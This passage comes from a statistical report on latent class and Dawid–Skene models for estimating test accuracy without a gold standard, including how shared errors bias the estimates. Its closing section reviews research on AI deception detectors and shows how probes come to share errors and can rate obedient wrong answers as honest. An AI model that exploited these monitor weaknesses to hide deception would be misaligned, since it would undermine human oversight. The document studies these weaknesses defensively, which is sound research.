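| Round 1 | 10.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| Round 2 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| Round 3 | 10.2% | 93.8% | 72.6% | 82.1% |
| Correct values | 10% | 100% | 70% | 80% |

In the first round, the new test has the fewest errors against the majority, so its results carry more weight in the second. Six people tested positive on the new test alone. Their probability of being ill starts at 0%, rises to 39% after one round and reaches 51% after two. Nine people tested negative on the new test but positive on both others. Their probability falls from 100% to 47% and then to 37%. The new test is perfect, so the six are all ill and the nine are all healthy. The estimates approach the correct values more and more slowly, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm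 as "slow but sure".

### One item by hand

Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, whether the true answer is yes or no. Before anyone votes, yes and no are equally likely. The best rater votes yes and the other two vote no.

If the true answer is yes, the first rater is right and the others are wrong:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.054

If it is no, the first rater is wrong and the others are right:

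0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.021

The probability of yes is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.021) = 0.72, so the better rater outweighs the majority.

Odds make it easier to see why. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 is right nine times for each error, so this vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9. The other two votes divide the odds by 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3) and 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), which leaves 2.57 to 1. Two dissenters with accuracies of 0.75 would each divide the odds by 3 and exactly cancel the first vote. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the method amounts to a weighted vote. A rater no better than a coin toss has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

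When raters have different error rates for different true answers, and one answer is more common, the result can be less intuitive. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which category 1 has a prevalence of 20% and category 2 has the remaining 80%:

| | Answer given | Probability of that answer if truly 1 | Probability of that answer if truly 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
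| Rater B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Two of the three raters chose category 1, but the probability that it is correct is only 11%, partly because category 1 is rare. Even if both categories were equally common, the probability would be only 34%, because raters A and B often answer 1 when the truth is 2, and rater C seldom answers 2 when the truth is 1.

If the two raters who voted no in the first example always made the same mistakes, their errors would not be independent. The second no vote would then add no information and should not count.

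### What convergence guarantees

Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the observed ratings under the current estimates, until the algorithm reaches a point where it can't improve. But *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) notes that the likelihood can have several peaks, and different starting values may lead to different ones. When the algorithm converges, its updates no longer raise the likelihood, but a higher peak may exist elsewhere. Even the estimates at the highest peak may be far from the truth if there are few ratings or the assumptions are false.

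One natural starting point, treating every category as equally probable for every item, does not work. Step 2 then gives each rater a table whose rows are all the same. Each answer therefore has the same probability whatever the true category, so step 3 returns the equal probabilities it started with. The algorithm stays at this point, which Zhao and colleagues call a saddle point, although the likelihood is higher elsewhere.

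Starting from the vote shares avoids that problem, and of the two mirror-image solutions described in the previous section, it usually leads to the one in which most raters are better than chance. If most raters are worse than chance, the algorithm is likely to reach the wrong solution and give the honest minority bad scores. Passonneau and Carpenter say that with too many adversarial raters the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies." A few such raters do no harm, because a rater who is reliably wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is reliably right.

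### The anaesthetists

Dawid and Skene demonstrated their method on ratings of patients' health before surgery. According to R Documentation's *anesthesia*, five anaesthetists assessed 45 patients from a standard form. The first anaesthetist assessed each form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four assessed each form once, for a total of 315 ratings.

Most of the resulting probabilities for individual patients were 0 or 1, which Zhao and colleagues find implausible given how much the anaesthetists disagreed. They single out two patients:

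| | Ratings | Original estimate | Estimate by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 3 | Three 1s, four 2s | 100% category 2 | 50% category 1, 50% category 2 |
| Patient 36 | Four 3s, three 4s | 100% category 4 | 73% category 3, 27% category 4 |

The original method treated the minority's answer for patient 36 as certain. There was little evidence to justify overruling the majority in this case, though doing so can be right. The anaesthetists used category 4 less than any other, and patient 11 was the only one they all placed in it, so the estimates of how they rate category 4 patients depend on very few patients. Once the algorithm places patient 36 in that category, this patient's own ratings make up much of the evidence, and the algorithm adjusts the error tables so that those ratings look normal.

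Small samples also produce estimated error rates of exactly zero. Because step 3 multiplies probabilities, a single rating with an estimated probability of zero rules out a category, whatever the other six ratings are. The model had to estimate 60 error rates and three prevalences from 315 ratings, so some zeros were to be expected. It also treated the first anaesthetist's three ratings of each patient as independent, although someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it again.

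The alternative estimates are less extreme, but not necessarily correct. In each round, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities implied by each rater separately, whereas Dawid and Skene multiply the evidence from all of them. Averaging tends to produce moderate probabilities even when the raters together provide strong evidence. Nobody knows the patients' true categories, so we can't tell from these data which set of estimates is closer to the truth. But the comparison shows that a reported probability of 100% can depend heavily on the choice of method.

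### Priors on the error rates

A prior on the error rates reduces the problem of zeros. It works like adding imaginary ratings to the real ones before calculating the error tables. If a rater has correctly identified all three ill patients, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rater's sensitivity is 100%. A prior equivalent to eight correct answers and two misses would lower the estimate to 11 out of 13, or 85%. If the rater had identified 300 out of 300, the same prior would lower it only to 99%.

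The Stan manual suggests a prior that favours raters who are better than chance. With four categories, this prior amounts to expecting, before seeing any data, that a rater will be right 77% of the time. It also makes the mirror-image solution less probable. A flat prior gives the same estimates as the 1979 method if the software computes the single most probable set of values.

### Learning a classifier at the same time

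Dawid and Skene's method uses only the ratings. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, also used the items themselves. They wanted to train a program to recognize cancer in medical images. Knowing for certain whether an image shows cancer requires a biopsy, which is expensive and invasive, so such programs often learn from radiologists' opinions.

They replace the prevalence in step 3 with the program's prediction for each image. Images then no longer all start with the same probability of cancer, and those the program classifies as likely malignant start higher. In step 2, they retrain the program on the current probabilities and re-estimate the radiologists' sensitivities and specificities. The program's predictions and the error-rate estimates thus improve each other.

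Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, of which biopsies had shown 497 to be malignant. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three poor. The sensitivities of the good ones were 90% and 80%, and those of the poor ones were between 55% and 60%. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen malignant region a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one:

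| Labels used for training | AUC of the program |
|---|---|
| Biopsy results | 0.915 |
| Joint estimation | 0.913 |
| Majority vote | 0.882 |

The method performed almost as well without the biopsies as with them. But the simulated radiologists erred independently, and each one's error rates were the same for every image, exactly as the model assumes. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists are better at some kinds of lesion than others.

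A second test used breast MRI scans that four real radiologists had read. The AUC was 0.909 with biopsy results, 0.879 with joint estimation and 0.828 with majority votes. Joint estimation was still clearly better than voting, but this time it did much worse than biopsy results. The estimated labels themselves were only slightly better than the majority vote, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937.

### Better starting values

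To reduce the risk of EM ending on the wrong peak, Zhang and colleagues start it from a rough error table for each rater. They divide the raters into three groups and average the answers within each, so the groups act roughly like three tests. They then estimate each group's error table from how the groups' answers vary together, two at a time and all three at once, and use the group tables to estimate each rater's. This extends the previous section's calculation, which used covariances and a three-way average, to any number of categories. The stage before EM is called a spectral method because it relies on eigenvalues.

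With this start, Zhang and colleagues proved that even one round of EM gives estimates whose error shrinks almost as fast as any method could achieve. With enough raters and items, the algorithm labels every item correctly with high probability. The proof requires that:

- raters err independently and have constant error tables, as in the original model;
- every category occurs, and every rater labels some of the items;
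- on average, each group is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one;
- each group's table distinguishes all the categories, so that no category's pattern of answers is just a mixture of the others'.

Individual raters may be worse than chance, as long as their group is not. The guarantee removes the worry about starting values, but only for data that fit the model.

### Panels of AI judges

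Developers often use language models as judges to grade the output of other AI systems, such as summaries or translations. Because individual judges have biases, many evaluations combine several. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes Dawid and Skene's algorithm as the classical starting point for combining their ratings. The algorithm suits this setting in that judges differ in quality and human labels are scarce. It fits poorly when judges fail together, and Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that overlapping training data and shared designs cause them to do so.

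Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, identified a different limitation, which arises even if the judges are independent. Judges often give marks from 1 to 5, and the Dawid–Skene model treats these as five unrelated categories. It has no way to represent the fact that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1, or that two summaries marked 4 may differ in quality. Ahn's method, AGORA, instead places each item on a continuous scale of quality, θ. The probability that a judge gives a mark of at least k is:

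P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ)))

The number α measures how sharply the judge's marks respond to quality, and the thresholds βₖ describe how lenient the judge is. On a five-point scale, each judge has five parameters instead of 20.

Ahn proved that if quality really is continuous, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene method levels off below the best achievable accuracy, however many items the judges rate. The remaining gap is its error floor. AGORA has no such floor under the same assumptions. Accuracy here is the squared correlation between a method's scores and the true quality, which is 1 for perfect scores. For a five-point scale, Ahn calculated these gaps:

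| Number of judges | Gap if judges are equally reliable | Gap if they differ in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The floor is negligible for five judges but not for 40. This is probably because many judges together can locate an item precisely on the continuous scale, while in the Dawid–Skene method they can only make it more certain which of five classes the item belongs to.

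The result requires that quality follow a normal distribution, that the judges' marks follow the formula above, and that their errors be independent for items of the same quality. Both methods' estimates must also converge in the standard way as the number of items grows. The proof that AGORA eventually does better than the other method assumes that the floor is above zero. Ahn established that it is by calculation for particular settings, and showed that the same then holds for almost all settings in the surrounding region.

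If quality instead comes in distinct classes, the Dawid–Skene model can be correct and has no floor. With two classes, it is as efficient as a version of AGORA adapted to classes. With more than two, it needs more items than that version to reach the same accuracy, about 3.6 times as many in Ahn's example with three classes and 12 times as many with five. The result therefore doesn't count against using the method to sort statements into lies and honest statements, if every statement is one or the other. It matters more if judges grade how misleading a statement is.

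Ahn also compared the methods on human ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. The judges were 100 random panels of five, drawn from ten language models. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings:

| | Simple average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 50 items | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
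| Chatbot replies, 50 items | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Chatbot replies, all 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations, 50 items | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

The Dawid–Skene method did worse than a simple average on all three tasks with 50 items, but with all the items it beat the average on all three and came close to AGORA. With 50 items and a five-point scale, it has to estimate 100 error rates from 250 marks, which is even fewer marks per error rate than it had for the anaesthetists. For panels of this size, a shortage of items is a bigger problem than the error floor.

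Both methods estimate how reliable a judge is only from the other judges' marks. If all the judges overrate long summaries, for example, their agreement looks like evidence of quality. Ahn warns that AGORA's scores inherit any bias all the judges share, and the same is true of Dawid and Skene's.

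## What happens when tests share their mistakes?

The methods in the last two sections assume that tests err independently among people with the same true status. This assumption is doubtful for many sets of medical tests. When it is false, the model treats agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy and overrates the tests that err together.

### Why medical tests err together

Two tests that look for the same substance, or for closely related ones, tend to fail on the same people. Some HIV tests detect antibodies to the viral protein p24, and others to the viral protein gp120. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note that the body's responses to these two proteins are closely related. A person with a weak response to one may therefore test negative on both tests.

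Tests that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes if their results all depend on how severe the disease is. Culture, microscopy and a DNA test for tuberculosis are all more likely to be positive in a child who carries many bacteria, so all three tend to miss mild cases. A skin test may instead tend to miss the children whom the other tests find most easily, because children with very many bacteria may react to it less.

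People without the disease can also have something that triggers several tests. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. One form causes blood in the urine, but so do other conditions, and these can produce false positives on more than one test. Antibodies can remain in the blood after an infection has been cured. Results may even be linked if the same nurse carries out several of the tests.

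### How shared errors distort the estimates

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are ill and that three tests each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Test 3 errs independently of the others. Tests 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.08 among the ill and the same among the healthy, which is a correlation of 0.5. They are both wrong about 120 people, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. The investigator sees these counts:

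| Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 300 |
| + | + | − | 120 |
| + | − | + | 40 |
| + | − | − | 40 |
| − | + | + | 40 |
| − | + | − | 40 |
| − | − | + | 120 |
| − | − | − | 300 |

The formula for the covariance of two tests now needs an extra term. If c is their covariance within each class, then:

cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂ + c

Each test has a J of 0.6 (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The covariance of tests 1 and 2 is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.17, while each has a covariance of only 0.09 with test 3.

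An investigator who assumes independence leaves out c and applies the three-test formula from earlier in the report:

0.25 × J₁² = 0.17 × 0.09 / 0.09 = 0.17, so J₁ = 0.825

0.25 × J₃² = 0.09 × 0.09 / 0.17 = 0.048, so J₃ = 0.437

The three-way average is zero, so the estimated prevalence is 50%, which is correct. But although the three tests are equally good, the estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 91% for tests 1 and 2 and only 72% for test 3, the one that errs independently.

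Nothing in the data would warn the investigator, because these estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly. So do many others, if the assumed covariance changes with them:

| Assumed covariance of tests 1 and 2 within each class | Sensitivity and specificity of tests 1 and 2 | Sensitivity and specificity of test 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 72% |
| 0.08 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.13 | 70% | 95% |

The ranking of the tests thus depends on a number that the investigator has to assume.

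The bias is different if tests 1 and 2 share errors only among the ill. With a covariance of 0.08 among the ill and zero among the healthy, the independence model estimates the prevalence at 41%, the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 at 93% each, and the specificity of test 3 at 71%. Its other estimates are correct.

The results of tests 1 and 2 are exactly what they would be if 91 of the 500 ill people had a mild form of the disease that each test detects only 20% of the time, the same as its false positive rate. Those 91 people look healthy on tests 1 and 2, and the model classifies them as healthy, so most of the two tests' misses no longer count as misses. But test 3 is positive for about 73 of the 91, and the model counts these correct results as false positives.

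### Three ways to model the dependence

**Covariance terms.** The most direct repair adds c to the model as another unknown. For tests 1 and 2 among the ill:

P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ + c

P(only test 1 positive) = Se₁ × (1 − Se₂) − c

P(only test 2 positive) = (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ − c

P(both negative) = (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) + c

A positive c makes the tests agree more often but doesn't change each test's sensitivity. If the investigator in the example knew that c was 0.08, they could subtract it from 0.17 to get 0.09 for all three pairs, and the formula would give every test the correct 80%.

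Each pair of tests needs one such term among the ill and another among the healthy. These terms are limited because no probability can be negative. For two tests with 80% sensitivity, c cannot exceed 0.16. The limits become complicated for larger groups of dependent tests, and Okkaoglu and colleagues warn that the usual computational methods for enforcing them can distort the prior distributions in a Bayesian analysis.

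**Random effects.** In 1996 Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a model in which some patients are harder to diagnose than others. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, set out its equations. Each person has an unobserved value b, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an ill person, the probability of a positive result on test j is:

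P(test j positive | ill, b) = Φ(βⱼ + σb)

Here Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, using the cumulative normal distribution. The value βⱼ reflects how good the test is, and σ how much patients differ. The test's sensitivity is the average over all ill people:

Seⱼ = Φ(βⱼ / √(1 + σ²))

When σ is 1.5, a test with 80% sensitivity detects 94% of typical cases (b = 0), 51% of harder ones (b = −1) and 7% of very hard ones (b = −2). Two such tests err independently among people with the same b, but across all ill people they miss the same person about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

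In its simplest form, the model adds only two unknowns, a σ for the ill and another for the healthy, however many tests there are. But b then affects every test in the same way. Letting the strength of that effect vary between tests requires one unknown per test in each class. Even then, a single b cannot represent two separate pairs of dependent tests. A model for visceral leishmaniasis, another parasitic disease, may need to represent two such pairs, because two of the tests for it depend on how many antibodies the patient has, and two others on how many parasites are circulating.

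**Log-linear interactions.** A log-linear model gives each pattern of results a weight and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. For tests 1 and 2 among the ill, with y equal to 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one:

weight = exp(λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₁₂y₁y₂)

The interaction λ₁₂ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. In the example, the odds of a positive result on test 1 are 9 to 1 among ill people who are positive on test 2, and 2 to 3 among those who are negative on it. The ratio is 13.5, so λ₁₂ is 2.6. The other two λ values are both −0.41. The four patterns then have these weights:

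| Test 1 | Test 2 | Weight | Probability among the ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 6.00 | 72% |
| + | − | 0.67 | 8% |
| − | + | 0.67 | 8% |
| − | − | 1.00 | 12% |

Adding the first two rows gives test 1's sensitivity, 80%. This log-linear model adds as many unknowns as covariance terms do, but its probabilities are valid whatever values the λs take. It is also fast to fit. On one simulated data set of 2,000 people, Okkaoglu and colleagues fitted a log-linear model in 1.3 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for a model with covariance terms and 51 minutes for one with random effects.

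The next table compares the number of unknowns in each model with the number of free frequencies in the data. "One pair" and "every pair" refer to the pairs of tests that may be dependent, both among the ill and among the healthy. These labels cover models that use either covariance terms or log-linear interactions.

| Tests | Free frequencies | Independence | One pair | Simple random effects | Every pair |
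|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 43 |

With three tests, the investigator can use any of the repairs only by supplying some of the values, because the data cannot determine them all. Four or five tests allow a few dependence terms to be estimated, but the investigator has to choose which ones.

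### Different models, same data

Choosing the terms is difficult because models with different dependence can predict the same results. Suppose that the investigator adds a fourth test, which resembles test 3 and errs independently of all the others. Tests 1 and 2 still share errors only among the ill. There are now 15 free frequencies, more than enough for a model with one dependence term. But two such models fit perfectly:

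| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Tests 1 and 2, among the ill | Tests 3 and 4, among the healthy |
| Prevalence | 50% | 41% |
| Sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 | 80% | 93% |
| Specificity of tests 3 and 4 | 80% | 71% |

Model A is correct. Model B classifies the 91 hard cases as healthy. Tests 3 and 4 are each positive for most of those 91 people, so under Model B they appear to share false positives. Both models predict the same number of people for each of the 16 patterns of test results, so even a study of a million people could not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know something about how the tests work.

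Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the problem is general. A model that assumes the wrong kind of dependence between tests can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which is right. According to Koukounari and colleagues, this line of research found that the two main forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer, and few medical studies use more than ten.

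One of those two forms is the random-effects model. The other is Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model, in which some people are so clearly ill or so clearly healthy that every test classifies them correctly, and errors occur only among the rest. Koukounari and colleagues fitted both models and the independence model to five test results from each of 258 children near Lake Albert in Uganda. The tests included a urine test for schistosomiasis and microscopy of two stool samples.

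| | Independence | Random effects | Finite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 47% | 48% | 52% |
| Specificity of the urine test | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| Sensitivity of microscopy, first sample | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| p-value for fit | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

A small p-value means that the data are unlikely under the model. None of the three models has a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the test of fit rejects none of them. The finite mixture model fits slightly worse than the others, but that is a weak reason to discard its estimates.

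The differences are larger in the melioidosis data. In the reanalysis by Keddie and colleagues, the models that gave different estimates of culture's sensitivity also gave different estimates of the antibody tests' accuracy. Three random-effects models predicted the data about equally well but estimated the specificity of one of these tests at 74%, 65% and 62%.

Erosheva and Joutard note that Albert and Dodd recommend reporting the estimates from several models, with their standard errors. A wide range of estimates is a reason for caution, but even a narrow range offers limited reassurance, because all the models may be wrong in the same way. Koukounari and colleagues simulated studies of 250 people with a true prevalence of 8%, using random effects to generate the results. The different models gave similar estimates, but these could be far from the truth. Even the correct model, the one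 with random effects, estimated the prevalence at 12% in one simulated study and 38% in another.

### Checks that miss the problem or point to the wrong tests

Investigators often fit the independence model first and add dependence only if a chi-square or similar test shows a poor fit. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations, based on three real data sets, in which these fit tests lacked the power to detect relevant violations of independence at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies.

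The standard versions of these tests are also unreliable when many patterns are rare. Five diagnostic tests have 32 possible patterns of results, but only 17 occurred among the Ugandan children. Van Smeden and colleagues found that a bootstrap works better in this situation. It simulates many data sets from the fitted model to see how much mismatch chance alone would produce. The p-values in the table above come from a bootstrap of this kind.

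Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured how often the checks fail. They simulated four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among the ill. There were 504 settings, with:

- 500, 2,000 or 5,000 people;
- a prevalence of 20% or 50%;
- sensitivities and specificities of 60% or 90%;
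- a correlation between tests 1 and 2 of 0.5 or 0.9 among the ill.

They generated 1,000 data sets for each setting and fitted the independence model to all of them. The model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. It tended to underestimate the specificities of tests 3 and 4 and the prevalence, as in the example of the 91 hard cases.

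A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained it about 18% of the time, and only about 5% of the time in studies of 5,000 people. More data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true values.

Okkaoglu and colleagues then applied two overall tests of fit, called G² and χ². They also examined residual correlations, which are the differences between the observed correlation of each pair of tests and the correlation that the model predicts. The table shows how often each check signaled a problem:

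| | All data sets | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall G² test | 64.5% | 42.1% | 80.5% |
| Overall χ² test | 67.5% | 50.7% | 80.7% |
| Residual correlation of any pair | 74.3% | 58.5% | 86.9% |
| Residual correlation of tests 1 and 2 | 12.1% | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| Residual correlation of tests 3 and 4 | 64.9% | 46.6% | 80.0% |

With 500 people, the G² test missed the violation in more than half of the data sets. The last two rows show that the residual correlations flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, five times as often as the pair that shared errors.

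This happens because the model fits the strongest agreement in the data at the expense of weaker ones. In one setting, half of the people are ill and all four tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity. Tests 1 and 2 agree on 87% of people, and every other pair agrees on 82%. To match the 87%, the independence model overestimates the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. It then has to underestimate the accuracy of tests 3 and 4 to keep their agreement with the first two at 82%. The misfit therefore appears between tests 3 and 4, which the model predicts will agree on only 79% of people instead of 82%.

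The residual correlations did identify the right pair in some settings. When tests 1 and 2 had 60% sensitivity and specificity and tests 3 and 4 had 90%, the correlations flagged tests 1 and 2 every time and no other pair. But there was little need for a correction in that setting. The two accurate tests had the strongest agreement in the data, so the independence model's estimates were already unbiased.

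Researchers use residuals to choose dependence terms. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* analyzes four screening tests with latent class models. The two-class model fitted badly, and its residuals suggested a dependence between visual inspection and colposcopy with biopsy, a closer examination of the cervix that includes taking tissue. Adding a term for that pair reduced the mismatch between model and data from 150 to 85. The choice may well have been right, since both methods involve looking at the cervix. But the better fit is not strong evidence for it, because in the example of models A and B, adding a term for tests 3 and 4 would make the fit perfect and leave the estimates wrong.

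### When the repairs recover the truth

Keddie and colleagues also simulated a situation where investigators know which tests may share errors, but not whether those errors are shared among the infected, the uninfected or both. Each simulated study had five tests and 500 people, half of them infected. One test resembled a culture test, with 65% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and erred independently of the others. The other four resembled antibody tests, with 65% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a typical person. In the settings with dependence, random effects linked the errors of these four.

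The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true value when the antibody tests shared errors only among the infected:

| Model used for the analysis | Specificity of culture | Sensitivity of antibody tests | Specificity of antibody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture is perfect | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| All tests independent | 8% | 80% | 95% |
| Dependence among the infected | 97% | 96% | 98% |
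| Dependence among the uninfected | 8% | 79% | 96% |
| Dependence among both | 97% | 95% | 98% |

Both models that allowed for dependence among the infected worked well. Allowing for it only among the uninfected was no better than ignoring it. The most general model avoided this problem, but 3% to 13% of its analyses, depending on the setting, failed technical checks, and Keddie and colleagues excluded them.

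They recommend allowing for dependence between tests among infected people, even if researchers are unsure that it exists. Doing so when there was no dependence reduced precision by no more than 2%. This is good advice for a study like the simulated one, but the simulation gave every dependence model the correct group of four tests and used the same kind of random effects to generate the data as to analyze them.

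The 2026 simulation by Okkaoglu and colleagues is a harder test, because they often analyzed the data with a different model from the one that generated it. They based three settings on real studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis. In a fourth, invented setting, four of five tests shared errors among both the ill and the healthy. For each setting, they generated data in three ways (with covariance terms, random effects or log-linear interactions) and at three sample sizes (500, 2,000 and 5,000 people). Each of the 36 scenarios had 1,250 data sets. They analyzed all the data with log-linear models that allowed for dependence between the correct pairs of tests.

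For HIV, every model gave unbiased estimates with 2,000 people, including the one that assumed independence. That is probably because two of the four tests detected more than 99% of infections, which left little doubt about who was infected. The independence model still fitted the data badly, so a poor fit does not always mean the estimates are wrong.

For visceral leishmaniasis, the log-linear models recovered the true values when the data came from log-linear interactions or covariance terms. When the data came from random effects, the models overestimated the four sensitivities by 3 to 7 percentage points on average. With 5,000 people, the errors were about half as large.

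Childhood tuberculosis was more difficult. Only about a quarter of the children were ill, and four of the five tests shared errors. Even with 2,000 children, the log-linear models overestimated two sensitivities considerably:

| How the data were generated | Average error for culture | Average error for the DNA test |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects | +11 points | +10 points |
| Covariance terms | +13 points | +9 points |
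| Log-linear interactions | +7 points | +7 points |

In the last row, the estimates are biased even though the model is exactly right. Okkaoglu and colleagues attribute this to too little data, since the errors were much smaller with 5,000 children. Few diagnostic studies are that large. The independence model's errors were larger and stayed about the same regardless of the number of children.

In the invented setting, most errors were smaller, at 2 to 4 points. But when the data were generated using covariance terms, the log-linear model's errors grew as the number of people rose from 2,000 to 5,000, which suggests that the model could not represent the dependence correctly.

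Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried including every pair of tests, with priors that pull weak interactions toward zero. Investigators would then not have to choose the pairs. This worked nearly as well as knowing the correct pairs in the three settings based on real studies, where the models allowed dependence only among the ill. In the fourth setting, where the models allowed dependence in both classes, 22% of the analyses failed to converge on stable estimates, and about half failed with 5,000 people. The estimates were clearly worse than with the correct pairs, though better than those from the independence model.

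The repairs therefore work best when investigators already know which tests share errors and in which class, and have data on thousands of people. Without that knowledge, the repairs can still reduce the bias, but it is hard to tell by how much.

### The case for using the models anyway

Shared errors also affect the alternatives to latent class models. In this section's first example, scoring test 3 against an "any positive" composite of tests 1 and 2 gives an apparent sensitivity of 66% and specificity of 71%. The true values are both 80%, so the independence model's estimate of 72% for each is closer. For test 1, scored against the same kind of composite of tests 2 and 3, neither method is clearly better. The composite gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 88%, and the independence model gives 91% for both.

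Keddie and colleagues conclude from their simulation that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than wrongly treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

If its dependence structure is right, a latent class model also uses more of the data than a composite does. An "any positive" composite treats a person with one positive result the same as a person with four. The model estimates how likely each person is to be ill, giving more weight to more accurate tests and less to a test that mostly repeats another. The thesis *diagnostic research in the absence of a gold standard* concludes that composites can cause large biases and that researchers should use latent class analysis with caution.

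Readers can judge a model's assumptions only if researchers report them. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a systematic review, covered 64 studies. Of these, 61% used a model that assumed two classes with independent errors, and 28% reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance. Under the STARD-BLCM reporting guidelines for Bayesian latent class studies, researchers should now state whether they assumed that the tests were conditionally independent or dependent, which allows someone who knows how the tests work to challenge the assumption.

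## Do AI detectors make independent errors?

The corrections in the previous section work best when investigators know which tests share errors. Researchers who build truth detectors for AI systems rarely know this, but they have several reasons to expect that some detectors do share errors.

### How detectors come to share errors

Probes for the same model often use the same activations. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception on a single layer of the model Gemma 2 9B. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Correlated scores don't by themselves show correlated errors, since two perfect detectors would agree completely. But the best all-round probe had an average AUC of only 0.72 across ten datasets, where 0.5 is chance, so much of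 what the scores have in common is probably something other than honesty.

Training data can also mislead different probes in the same way. In most training sets for lie detection, the honest answers also do what the model has been asked or trained to do, so a probe may learn to detect obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then comparing how probes rated a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets and an incorrect answer in the right kind. They applied nine existing or adapted probes to the model Llama 3.3 70B. Eight had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest. The ninth did well on this test but ranked answers the wrong way round on several others. The training sets ranged from a single question to almost 130,000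 responses, but using different data did not prevent the shared mistake.

Judges work from text instead of activations, but their developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Some statements may also cause errors in detectors of every kind. Any judge that has learned a popular misconception can mark it as true. Natarajan and colleagues found that a standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive.

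### The nine-judge study

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. The nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

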